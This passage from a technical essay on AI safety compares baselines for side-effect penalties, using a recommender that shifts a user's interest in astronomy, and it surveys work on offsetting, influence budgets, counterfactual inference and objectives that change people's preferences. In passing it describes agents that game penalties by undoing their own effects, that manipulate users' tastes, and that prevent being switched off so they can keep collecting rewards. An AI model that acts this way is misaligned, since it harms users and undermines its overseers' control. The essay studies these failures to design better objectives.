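Now suppose that at step 4 the recommender shows the user a run of dull astronomy articles, which immediately lower her interest by 6 points. This offsets the recommender's earlier push, so at step 5 her interest is 40, the same as it would have been under inaction.

The next table gives the total penalty over steps 1 to 5. With rollouts, the recommender is penalized for the difference each action makes three steps later.

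| Baseline for the penalty | Does nothing | Adds the film | Adds the film, then corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Inaction from step 0 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Default policy from step 0 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Under start-anchored inaction, the correction lowers the recommender's penalty by 6 at step 5 and would do the same at every later step. Under stepwise inaction, it adds a penalty of 6, because doing nothing at step 4 would have left her interest at 46. Without rollouts, the recommender receives this penalty for restoring her interest but none for raising it in the first place. Rollouts add the missing penalty for raising it but don't remove the one for restoring it.

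The baseline's starting point matters when an agent needs to undo a harmful effect of its own action. In the example of the open front door, the agent can save the vase from the wind by closing the door on its way to the shop. In Krakovna and colleagues' analysis, stepwise inaction with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the wind will break it. The penalty applies whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the vase will break by default, so walking away adds no penalty. Start-anchored inaction instead compares the outcome with a house that the agent never left, where the vase is intact. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, so Krakovna and colleagues recommend starting the baseline at the beginning.

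A start-anchored baseline also encourages an agent to undo things it should leave done. Suppose the user had asked for something to revive her interest in astronomy, and the recommender earns its reward when she finishes the film. It can collect the reward and then bore her until her interest falls back to the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this problem with a grid world in which an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back on the belt.

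Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, which is only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the vase unbroken, because that is the reason for taking it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues make the same distinction and explain why reward functions so often fail to capture it. Designers tend to reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the end of the film, without listing the consequences that made the task worth doing. Those consequences therefore get no reward, and the penalty treats them like any other deviation.

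### Whether the task reward can mark the difference

Krakovna and colleagues think the task reward can solve this. They accept that designers can't list everything an agent should not do, but argue that specifying what it should do includes specifying which effects belong to the task. Designers could therefore keep the start-anchored baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task remains done. In the conveyor-belt example, the agent would receive a reward of 1 at each step where the vase is intact.

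Lindner and colleagues doubt this, partly because a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to pursue those states and ignore their side effects. In the astronomy example, undoing the push reduces the recommender's penalty by 6 a step, so the reward for the user's revived interest has to exceed 6 a step. If the designers knew that figure, they could set the reward at 6.1 and leave the recommender little to gain by causing damage elsewhere. Otherwise, they have to add a generous margin, and the recommender will accept side effects with penalties up to that margin.

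They also point out that many tasks have no completion state because rewards build up along the way, as when a recommender gets a small reward for each click. An agent that keeps getting rewards after finishing its task would lose further rewards if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

The reply is weaker still for a fragile variable. Krakovna and colleagues' remedy works for a vase because intact is clearly better than broken. If designers could safely reward the recommender for keeping a user's interest at 46 instead of 40, they would hardly need a baseline for her interest. Designers can still use the remedy for the robust state. They may also be able to use it when the user has stated what change she wants, though they then have to decide how far to trust a request that the system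 may have influenced.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph. If the task is to reach a goal state, its consequences are the variables that the goal state directly causes. A baseline could forbid the agent to interfere with those variables while letting it offset everything else. This gives the right answer for the conveyor belt, since taking the vase off the belt keeps it whole. But a goal can also have direct effects that nobody wanted. If finishing the documentary revives the user's interest and also keeps her up until three in the morning, both are consequences of the goal, so the rule forbids the agent to interfere with either. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

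### How far back the agent should look

Naiff and Goel propose judging offsetting by how long ago the agent caused the effect. People usually want a recent, temporary effect undone, as when a robot closes the door behind it. Reversing an old change can do serious harm once people rely on it. A start-anchored penalty does not account for this, so the agent will reverse its past actions as far as it can, even those it took before anyone asked it to limit its impact.

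Naiff and Goel's compromise lets the agent choose a whole policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares the result with $\tau$ steps of inaction from the present state. The baseline is start-anchored, but it resets with every window. The agent has a reason to offset effects within a window, and it takes everything that happened before the window as given. With a five-step window from step 0, the recommender has a reason to remove the film before the user watches it. With two-step windows, the first ends at step 2 with her interest at 46, the same as under inaction. The second begins with the film already on the watchlist, so its baseline includes the 6 points. The recommender is not penalized for the film and would be penalized for removing it. Naiff and Goel acknowledge that both problems remain, with offsetting inside the window and delayed effects beyond it.

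They also review a penalty that Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, which charges for changes in the deviation. With $d_t$ for the distance from the baseline at step $t$, the agent pays $\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t$ at each step. When the designers discount and add these charges, the intermediate terms cancel, and only the distance at the end remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t\right)=\gamma^T d_T-d_0$$

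Here $T$ is the last step, and $d_0$ is zero if the baseline starts from the actual state. Without discounting, the recommender receives a penalty of 6 when the user's interest jumps at step 3 and a reward of 6 when the dull articles cancel the effect. The agent can therefore make whatever temporary changes its task requires, provided it reverses them before the end. This works better for furniture than for people, because a recommender could make a user miserable for a month and receive no net penalty if she had recovered by the last step.

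### What imputation leaves alone

Imputation creates no such incentives. If the designers impute start-anchored inaction, they compute the recommender's return as though the user's interest were 44, 42 and 40 at steps 3 to 5, whatever its actual level. Boring her with dull articles doesn't change those numbers, so the recommender has no incentive to undo the film's effect, whether that effect was accidental or the purpose of recommending the film.

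The agent also has no reason to prevent delayed harm. At step 2, when the film is still unwatched, removing it from the watchlist would not increase the recommender's return through her interest. If the vase in the door example is the fragile variable, the designers compute the agent's return with an intact vase whether or not it closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. Similarly, the agent in the barging example of Farquhar and colleagues has no reason to help the person out of the river.

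Imputation therefore suits stable variables, while a penalty at least gives the agent a reason to notice the changes it has started in an unstable one.

But a penalty can also make the agent reverse changes it did not cause, as with the user whose friend got her interested in cycling. A wrong forecast of drift is enough to cause this. Suppose the user's interest in astronomy would naturally fade by only 1 point a step, but the designers' baseline still assumes 2. By step 5, if the recommender has done nothing, her interest is at 45 while the baseline is at 40, so the recommender can avoid a penalty of 5 by putting her off astronomy.

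### Small steps that add up

If the baseline restarts at every step, an agent can move a variable a long way without ever making a large deviation. Suppose a user's interest starts at 50 and would fall to 10 after 20 steps under inaction. A feed adds 1 point at each step, and its designers forbid any action that takes her interest more than 1.5 points from its stepwise-inaction value. The gap is 1 at every step, so the feed never breaks the limit, yet after 20 steps her interest is 30 instead of 10. Comparing her final interest with its starting value would show only a decline and miss the feed's effect.

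Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on the speed and the total amount of influence. They compare a system's policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$, and measure the distance $d$ between the preferences they expect a person to have at step $t$ under each. With $z$ for the person's preferences, this distance is

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[z_t],\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[z_t]\big)$$

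A policy is admissible only if $\Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}$ at every step and $\sum_t\Delta_t\le B$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest shift the system may cause in a single step and $B$ is a budget for cumulative influence.

The formula for $\delta_{\max}$ doesn't match its description as a speed limit if the reference path starts at the beginning. $\Delta_t$ is then the whole gap that has built up by step $t$, not just the part that the latest step added, so $\delta_{\max}$ is a strict limit on total displacement. The feed that adds 1 point a step would have a gap of 2 at step 2 and break a limit of 1.5, although it never moves faster than 1 point a step. If the designers restart the reference path at each step, $\delta_{\max}$ does limit speed, but the feed can still add its 20 points. To limit speed with a baseline that starts at the beginning, they could bound the change in the gap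 from one step to the next and set a separate ceiling on the gap itself.

The cumulative budget catches slow influence, but it measures how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. For the steady feed, the gaps add up to 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. A budget of 50 would stop it at step 10, when the sum reaches 55. The same budget allows a shift of 25 points that lasts for two steps, but not a shift of 1 point that lasts for 51 steps. Choosing $B$ therefore also means choosing a time horizon, and a permanent change, such as a hobby someone takes up because of a recommendation, will eventually exhaust any fixed budget. As the budget runs low, the system also gains an incentive to reverse its earlier influence to make room for more, so a limit leads to offsetting too, but later than a penalty would.

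Because Kanwal and Tran compare expected preferences, opposite effects can cancel out. If a policy is equally likely to raise a person's interest by 20 points or lower it by 20, the expected value doesn't change and $\Delta_t$ is zero. Comparing whole distributions would avoid this.

Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a starting point and leave the distance, the limits and the reference policy for others to choose. They suggest minimal intervention as the reference in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also say that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where a person's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. A tight limit on influence would then rule out help as well as manipulation.

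### When an agent disagrees with its later self

In July 2020, Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in a post called *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He calls an agent *time-inconsistent* if it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can choose later. Such an agent can be exploited, because its environment can extract reward from it without giving it anything it wants in return.

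In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. It also receives an attainable-utility penalty for changes in its ability to reach a red button, although reaching that button earns no reward. The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves and brings the robot from seven squares away from the red button to three, then back to seven. A detour of 46 moves never brings it closer to the red button than seven squares, but takes it as far as 30 squares away, which reduces its ability to reach that button. Armstrong then lets the robot block itself, without using a move, from turning south towards the red button for a certain number of time steps. Under stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized once for the block and can then take the direct route to the blue button without further penalty.

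The argument is easiest to check for start-anchored inaction, which compares the robot with one that stays seven squares from the red button. Suppose reaching the red button is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each move it takes to get there. From $n$ squares away, the robot's penalty is the difference between $0.9^n$ and $0.9^7$. Along the direct route the distances are 6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the penalties add up to about 0.94. If the robot could arrange for the red button to always be exactly seven turns away, its penalty would be zero. It would give up anything less than 0.94 for such a restriction, even though the restriction rules out only moves that it never meant to make. The fixed-state baseline gives the same result, because its comparison robot also stands still.

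A commenter on the post agrees that all these baselines can produce the effect, but adds that it is sometimes welcome, because an agent that accepts losses to keep its abilities narrow may be safer than one that gains power in general.

The argument depends on what the penalty measures. Armstrong's robot gains from the block because its penalty depends on what it *could* do, and blocking an action changes that. A penalty on $z$ itself doesn't depend on what the agent could do. The user's interest at step 5 is 46 whether or not the recommender could have shown her something else. Under start-anchored inaction, the baseline values of 44, 42 and 40 are fixed in advance, so the penalty is an ordinary cost that depends on the state and the step. Under stepwise inaction, the penalty depends on the current state and the previous one. With costs like these, a plan that is best at step 0 is still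 best at step 2.

The problem returns if the agent scores whole plans against a baseline that restarts at each decision. Both Naiff and Goel's window and Lindner and colleagues' suggestion of rollouts under the agent's current policy can lead to this, if the agent is free to plan again at every step. Suppose a film studio pays the recommender 4 for putting the documentary on the watchlist, and the recommender looks ahead to step 5. At step 0 its options are:

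- do nothing, for a score of 0;
- add the film and leave it there, for 4 − 18 = −14;
- add the film and remove it at step 2, for 4 − 0 = 4.

The recommender adds the film, planning to remove it later. At step 2 it plans again, and the new baseline includes the film, so her interest under inaction is now 50, 48 and 46. Removing the film would lower her interest to 44, 42 and 40, for a penalty of 18, while leaving it incurs no penalty. The recommender therefore leaves it and ends up with the result it rated at −14 two steps earlier.

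A recommender that foresaw this at step 0 would do nothing, or would accept a loss of up to 4 to schedule the removal in advance. This is time-inconsistency by Armstrong's definition, although here the restriction rules out something the later agent would actually do. The designers can prevent it by holding the agent to its plan until the window closes, or by keeping the baseline that started at step 0.

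Stepwise inaction without rollouts also avoids the disagreement, since the recommender's planning accounts from the outset for a penalty of 6 for removing the film and none for leaving it. It adds the film at step 0 and never plans to remove it.

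## What can be inferred about a baseline over many steps

In the astronomy example, the user's interest faded by exactly 2 points a step, so the designers could calculate what it would have been without the film. Real interests also change by chance, which gives "what it would have been" two possible meanings. It can be a prediction of how the interest of a user like her would develop under the default policy, or a reconstruction of what this user's interest would have been without the film, given everything else that happened to her. Suppose her sister took up astronomy in the third week and talked about it constantly. The reconstruction has to take this into account, while the prediction includes it only as a remote possibility.

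To make the difference exact, treat each step as a fixed function with a chance input:

$$z_{t+1}=g(s_t,z_t,a_t,u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ stands for all the chance influences at step $t$. For a prediction, the designers draw new values of $u_t$ and run $g$ under the default policy. For a reconstruction, they work out which values of $u_t$ could have produced the observed path, then rerun $g$ with those values and the default actions. Causal researchers call the prediction *interventional* and reserve *counterfactual* for the reconstruction. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a patient whose blood sugar rises after insulin, a rare reaction. To estimate how this patient would have done on another treatment, a doctor should hold fixed whatever caused that reaction.

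### Fresh and shared randomness

A variable $z$ starts at 0 and, if left alone, moves up or down by 1 with equal chance at each of four steps. The agent does nothing, and the baseline is also inaction. Each step adds 1 to the mean square of $z$, so it is 4 at the end.

If the designers toss new coins for the baseline, the actual and baseline values are independent, and their mean squared difference is 4 + 4 = 8. If they reuse the tosses that moved the actual $z$, the two paths coincide and the difference is 0. They can also compare the distribution of $z$ with that of the baseline, as the grid-world benchmark SafeLife does. The two distributions are identical, so this difference is also 0.

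A penalty of 8 for doing nothing would be harmless if every policy incurred it. The table also includes a policy that holds $z$ at 0 and one that lowers $z$ whenever it would have risen and raises it whenever it would have fallen. The last column gives the smallest mean squared difference over all pairings of actual and baseline outcomes.

| What the agent does | Fresh randomness | Shared randomness | Distributions |
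|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds $z$ at 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reverses every move | 8 | 16 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, the agent can halve its penalty by holding $z$ still. The expected penalty is the variance of $z$, plus the variance of the baseline, plus the squared difference between their means, and the agent can reduce the variance of $z$. A recommender would therefore have a reason to stop a user's tastes from changing, even though the designers chose a baseline that allows for change. Averaging many baseline runs before the comparison makes this worse, because the penalty is then 4 for doing nothing and zero for holding $z$ still.

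Comparing distributions removes that incentive but does not detect the reversal. A recommender could turn every future astronomer into a cyclist and every future cyclist into an astronomer without penalty, if the two groups were the same size. Only shared randomness gives doing nothing the lowest penalty and reversal the highest. It also requires the most knowledge, since the designers need to know both the function $g$ and the chance influences on this particular user.

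The choice between fresh and shared draws matters less for imputation, because nobody compares the imputed $z$ with the actual one. Both kinds of draw have the same distribution over the four steps, and they give the same expected return unless the same chance event also affects the robust state. Suppose an eclipse in the third week fills the platform with eclipse videos and gets people interested in astronomy. With fresh draws, the designers may score the recommender in a world where the videos appear without the added interest in astronomy. Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective with the same chance events in both runs, but they suggest estimating the baseline with sampling rules that draw $z$ afresh.

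### The variable that has to take two values

A platform can estimate path-specific effects by experiment for a single step. The designers show the feed under evaluation to some randomly chosen users and record $s_1$, show the default feed to others and record $z_1$, and combine the two distributions. They need only assume that the chance influences on $s_1$ and $z_1$ are independent.

Over more steps, it generally fails. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the condition. Draw the causal graph and mark as *blocked* the arrows that should carry only the default influence. A path is blocked if it contains a blocked arrow. Experiments cannot identify the effect of $X$ on $Y$ if some variable $W$ has all three of these:

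- an unblocked path from $X$ to $W$;
- an unblocked path from $W$ to $Y$;
- a blocked path from $W$ to $Y$.

If no variable has all three, experiments do identify the effect, as long as no hidden factor influences two variables in the graph.

One example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both treatments affect survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never had AZT. They block the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Pneumonia then fits the description of $W$, because it affects survival both directly and through the blocked antibiotics, so researchers can't answer the question with experiments. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this graph a headache affects survival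 only through the painkillers.

Researchers call $W$ a *recanting witness*. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that $W$ gets this name because it has to behave as though the treatment were active along one path and, like a witness who changes their story, as though it were inactive along another.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but appear to reverse it. They write that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such $W$. But to show why experiments can't identify their effects, they give $S_1$, the robust state after the first action, as an example of such a $W$. This makes sense only with the original wording, in which the effect is unidentifiable if and only if such a $W$ exists. Both *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) state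 the criterion that way.

Let $S_1$ record whether a user becomes a heavy user of the platform after the first week's feed. Heavy use narrows her tastes, $Z_2$. The following week, the platform earns 1 if she is a heavy user with narrow tastes, and 0 otherwise. To score a new feed, the designers need her usage under the new feed, since that part of the effect is legitimate. They also need her tastes as they would have been under the default feed, which depend on her usage under the default feed. $S_1$ causes trouble because the designers need two values of it for one person in one week.

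Suppose experiments show that half of all users become heavy users under either feed. This is compatible with very different facts about individuals:

| Who becomes a heavy user | Imputed return of the new feed |
|---|---|
| The same people under both feeds | 0.5 |
| Under the new feed, exactly those who would not under the default | 0 |
| Each person independently under each feed | 0.25 |

No experiment can distinguish these cases, because nobody can live through the same week with both feeds. The imputed return of the default feed is 0.5 in all three, so the new feed may be just as good or worth nothing.

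The designers could avoid the problem by blocking fewer arrows. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the manipulated variable. For the recommender, the designers would cut the direct arrow from the feed to tastes and keep the arrow from usage to tastes. They could then estimate the effect from experiments, but the control incentive would return. Cutting the arrow from usage to tastes removes that incentive but also creates the recanting witness.

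### Ways round the problem

Farquhar and colleagues mention simulation, stronger assumptions and bounds. A simulator can run the same user twice with the same random numbers, which no experiment can do. But two simulators that match every experiment can still give different results for individuals. In the random walk, one program might raise $z$ when a random number exceeds one half and lower it otherwise. Another might follow that rule when the agent does nothing, but reverse it when the agent posts a harmless greeting. In both programs, $z$ is equally likely to rise or fall whether or not the agent posts a greeting. If the runs with and without greetings use the same random numbers, an agent that posts a greeting at every step incurs a penalty of 0 in the first program and 16 in the second. So the designers have to justify how the program uses its random numbers as well as the probabilities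 it produces.

For the stronger assumptions, Farquhar and colleagues cite work by James Robins and Thomas Richardson on counterfactual independence. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reports that when there is a recanting witness, the usual assumption that each variable has its own independent source of chance isn't enough. The designers also need an assumption about how the witness's value under one action relates to its value under another. Treating the two values as independent gives 0.25 in the usage example. Independence is a strong claim about people, since somebody who spends every evening on her phone with one feed would probably do so with another.

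Assuming that counterfactual worlds are independent is more useful when the effect of interest keeps the witness at one value. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies such an effect, where the treatment acts through a later variable while the earlier one, the witness, stays at its untreated value. For a recommender, this would mean holding usage at its default level throughout, which would exclude the legitimate benefit of a feed that people want to use more.

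*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* also develops Robins and Richardson's idea of splitting the treatment into parts that a future trial could administer separately, which avoids such assumptions. A platform could, for instance, randomise its notifications separately from its choice of articles and measure how each affects usage and tastes. But the paper finds that such trials no longer correspond to the original path-specific effects when there is a recanting witness. Splitting the feed doesn't split usage, which would still affect tastes in any trial.

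Experiments can measure part of what the designers want. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) divides a treatment's effect into four paths and finds that the two running through the witness are generally unidentifiable. The formulas imply that the sum of these two effects is identifiable, because the problematic term cancels. A platform could learn how much a feed earns by changing usage, but not how much of that comes from people using the service more and how much from that use narrowing their tastes.

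Bounds require no assumptions about individuals. In the usage example, the imputed return lies between 0 and 0.5, a range too wide to help the designers much. If 90% of users became heavy users under each feed, at least 80% would do so under both, and the return would lie between 0.8 and 0.9. Bounds are therefore most useful when chance plays a small part.

Another approach is to change the question. In their work on mediation over time, Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen replace path-specific effects with randomised substitutes. They give each person a random draw from the values that similar people have under the default, rather than the value she herself would have had. Experiments can supply the distribution of those values. The sampling rules for the default-policy baseline work in much the same way.

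In the usage example, a random draw gives the new feed a return of 0.25, however individuals behave. The default feed actually earns 0.5, but the draw gives it 0.25 too, because drawing at random breaks the link between heavy use and narrow tastes. The designers must therefore compare the new feed's score with a default score computed in the same way. Otherwise, the draw will create an apparent loss of 0.25.

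### When the observed path stops helping

Reconstruction uses what happened to a person to infer what else might have happened to her. Kazemi and colleagues show that this can stop working as the actual and counterfactual paths separate. They study the *Gumbel-max model*, a popular way to turn a Markov decision process into a causal model. At each step, a random score is added to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability, and the state with the highest total becomes the next state. Observing which state occurred gives information about the random scores, which are then reused in the counterfactual world.

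If the observed and counterfactual situations have no possible next state in common, the observation gives no information about the scores that matter for the counterfactual. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the counterfactual probabilities then equal the ordinary predicted ones, and they say that the observed path has lost its *influence*.

Suppose the agent in the random walk raises $z$ from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change, and then does nothing for four steps. The next actual value is 0 or 2, while the next baseline value is −1 or 1. The two paths always remain an odd number apart, so their possible next values never overlap, and the Gumbel-max model uses new coin tosses for the baseline at every step. The mean squared difference at the end is 1 + 8 = 9. If the same tosses moved both paths, it would be 1. Without the change, the model reproduces the observed path exactly and the difference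 is 0, so the change raises the penalty from 0 to 9.

A gap of 2 has an odder effect, since an observed rise then makes a counterfactual *fall* more likely. Suppose the observed $z$ rises from 0 to 1, while the counterfactual $z$ is at 2 and can move to 1 or 3. The observed rise means that state 1 scored higher than state −1, so state 1 probably has a high score, and the probability that it also scores higher than state 3 is two in three. The model attaches chance to the state where $z$ arrives, which may suit a list of medical conditions but makes little sense for a quantity such as interest in astronomy.

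Kazemi and colleagues remove actions that lead to states where the observation has no influence. Because this can tie the counterfactual path too closely to the observed one, they also offer a looser rule that requires influence at least once every set number of steps. They find good policies that satisfy such rules in a grid world and in models of an epidemic and of sepsis. They can choose which alternative actions to consider because their aim is to explain how a decision-maker could have done better. Designers with a default policy must take the actions it prescribes, but they can still use the test to find out when a baseline no longer reflects a particular user, and then restart it from her actual state.

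The loss of influence results partly from the chosen model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the range of counterfactual probabilities across all causal models that fit the same decision process. For the walk with a gap of 1, its formulas allow the baseline to rise with any probability between 0 and 1, including the Gumbel-max model's one half. Across these models, the mean squared difference after the nudge can be anything from 1, if the paths always move together, to 17, if they always move in opposite directions.

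Lally and colleagues point out that ranges this wide quickly become useless over several steps, so they add two assumptions. One is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual world. With a gap of 2, this rules out the natural model in which one toss moves both paths the same way, because in that model the counterfactual $z$ would go to 3 and never to 1, the observed outcome. Lally and colleagues let users drop assumptions that don't suit their problem, and designers working with a quantity should probably drop this one.

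With both assumptions, the average width of the range is 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world, 0.14 in a sepsis simulator and 0.55 in a more random version of the grid world. Without them, the widths are similar, at 0.10, 0.14 and 0.65.

The same experiments illustrate that averages are much easier to predict. Lally and colleagues used up to 100 paths from a poor policy to estimate the return of a better one in the more random grid world. Averaged over the paths, their bounds contained the true return, and the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. A causal model can thus be wrong about every individual and still accurately predict what a policy does on average, which is all that designers need if they compare distributions.

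Others pick one causal model by assumption. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, assume *noise monotonicity*, which roughly means that a higher value of the chance input never produces a lower-ranked outcome. In the random walk, this makes both paths rise or fall together, so the measured effect of the nudge is 1. Any decision process has a model that satisfies the assumption, so observed data can never refute it, and support for it has to come from knowledge of how the variable works. The assumption is at least plausible for a user's interest in astronomy, since a sister who talks about the stars would probably raise that interest under any feed.

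### When small actions have large effects

Even knowing every chance event perfectly doesn't help if the system magnifies small differences. If the distance between two paths doubles at every step, an action that moves $z$ by 0.001 puts it about 1 away from its baseline after ten steps, even with no randomness.

Lindner and colleagues argue that a deviation penalty in such an environment favours doing nothing. Suppose almost any action causes a deviation of about 10, and a useful one earns a task reward of 3. With a weight of $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty is 5 and the agent stays idle. With $\lambda=0.2$, the penalty is 2 and the agent acts, but it will also accept a harmful action with a deviation of 10, because the penalty depends only on the size of the deviation. The problem affects both start-anchored and stepwise inaction, although restarting the baseline helps if the paths take several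 steps to diverge.

How bad this is depends on which actions have large effects. Lindner and colleagues see little harm in a penalty that deters an agent from firing its weapons, but one that deters it from moving makes it useless. They also expect the problem to get worse as agents get better at prediction. A crude forecaster would give the same distribution of next month's weather whether or not a robot crosses the room. One with a powerful physics engine would predict a different sequence of storms in each case. Comparing distributions therefore protects against chaos only while the predictor cannot compute such detailed effects.

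A coarser description of the state can help, such as the share of a user's reading on each subject instead of the exact articles. But Lindner and colleagues note that large differences can appear in coarse features too, and that an advanced system may develop finer features of its own. They think the distance measure also has to help, by treating a hurricane differently from ordinary changes in the weather. For a fragile variable, this brings back the original problem that the designers don't know how to say which changes are bad.

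Penalising only changes in $z$ at least excludes changes in the weather from the penalty. This may not be enough, because one article can lead a reader to join a club and make new friends there with new interests. Imputation avoids the incentive to do nothing, because the designers use the same baseline for every action they compare. However, the imputed tastes may soon bear little relation to the real user's.

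### Learning the counterfactual directly

Designers who lack a simulator can train one. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study *counterfactual world models*, which also take in an observed transition and predict how it would have differed under another action. Such a model can reuse chance events from the record, such as the sister or the eclipse, whereas an ordinary model has to learn how likely they are. Kim and colleagues prove that the counterfactual model is easier to learn when chance events matter much more than actions. They found the same in a one-step test problem, where its predictive advantage grew as they added noise.

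They train the model on pairs of transitions that share their chance events but differ in state or action. They also prove a limit on its error in predicting the return of an alternative course of action with $n-i$ steps left:

$$\text{average error}\;\le\;2A\,(n-i)\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa\,(1+\log|\Omega|)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pairs and $|\Omega|$ is the number of candidate models, one of which must be exactly right. $A$ is the largest possible difference between an alternative return and the observed one. $\kappa$ limits how much more often any given situation occurs on the alternative path than in the training data. With ten steps left, about 8,000 candidate models, $\kappa=4$ and a million pairs, the limit is about $0.18A$. Doubling the number of steps doubles this limit, and the designers would need four times the data to bring it back down.

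The formula is about returns, but it suggests that a learned baseline for $z$ would be unreliable when $A$ or $\kappa$ is large. $A$ is large in a chaotic system. If a platform has mostly shown outrage, $\kappa$ is large for a balanced default policy because the data contain few long runs of balanced feeds.

Nobody can collect such pairs from real users, because that would mean observing the same person in the same week twice. Kim and colleagues instead train an ordinary world model of the type used to generate images, run it backwards to recover the chance input behind an observed transition, then run it forwards with that input and a different action. Under certain conditions, the result is exactly right for some causal model that fits the data, which may not be the true one.

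That is good enough for their purpose. They use "baseline" in another sense, for a number subtracted from the return to make training less noisy, and they prove that the training signal stays unbiased under any causal model consistent with the decision process. A deviation penalty has no such guarantee. In the random walk with a nudge, the penalty can be anywhere between 1 and 17 across models that fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

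## Formal results on objectives built from the baseline

Designers who knew exactly how a person would have changed without the agent would still have to turn that knowledge into an objective. Carroll and colleagues (2024) assume this knowledge and work out what an agent would do if it optimized various objectives perfectly. They find that every objective they try either leads the agent to influence people in ways those people may not want, or is so cautious that the agent often cannot do anything.

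A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, extends an ordinary MDP by replacing its single reward function with a family of them, $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ the person could be in. The transition function gives the next $s$ and $\theta$ from the current $s$, $\theta$ and action. So $\theta$ is the fragile variable, and it also determines how the person judges what the agent does.

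A designer could treat $\theta$ as part of the state and write a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle which $\theta$ should count. The obvious choice is to evaluate each step by the person's $\theta$ at that step, but the function could instead use their initial $\theta$, among other options. The choice matters whenever no single policy is best under every *reachable* $\theta$, meaning every $\theta$ that some policy could bring about. They call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*.

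Bob, the man whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is in a problem of this kind. His ratings for a single step are:

| | The system leaves him alone | The system exposes him |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

An exposure makes Bob a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and a step without one restores his original views. If each step is scored by the rating Bob gives it at the time, ten exposures total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while ten steps of inaction total 100. Over two steps, exposure totals 0 and inaction totals 20, so a table in the paper's appendix wrongly lists exposure as optimal at every horizon.

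### Influence and incentives for influence

For Carroll and colleagues, influence is any change in the distribution of a person's course of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta$, relative to the do-nothing policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for it has this effect:

$$\mathbb P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi^*)\neq\mathbb P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every optimal }\pi^*$$

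Their definition needs a small correction so that the course ends at $\theta_H$ instead of $\theta_{H-1}$. At $\theta_{H-1}$ the last action has not yet had any effect, so under the current definition a one-step policy could never influence anybody. But they mean to include such policies, since one of their examples is a recommender that looks one step ahead and misleads the user for a click.

Because the definition compares distributions, it misses the agent that reverses every move of a random walk. Under the definition, an objective also creates no incentive for influence if at least one optimal policy avoids it. In the barging example of Farquhar and colleagues, pushing the person doesn't change the best imputed return, so one optimal policy leaves the person alone and the objective creates no incentive. Training could still settle on a policy that pushes the person.

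### Four objectives

Of the eight objectives in the paper, these four use a baseline:

| Objective | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Initial reward | Maximizes $\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$ |
| Natural-shifts reward | Maximizes $\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t\sum_\theta \mathbb P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$ |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximizes $\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$ among policies with $\mathbb P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=\mathbb P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$ |
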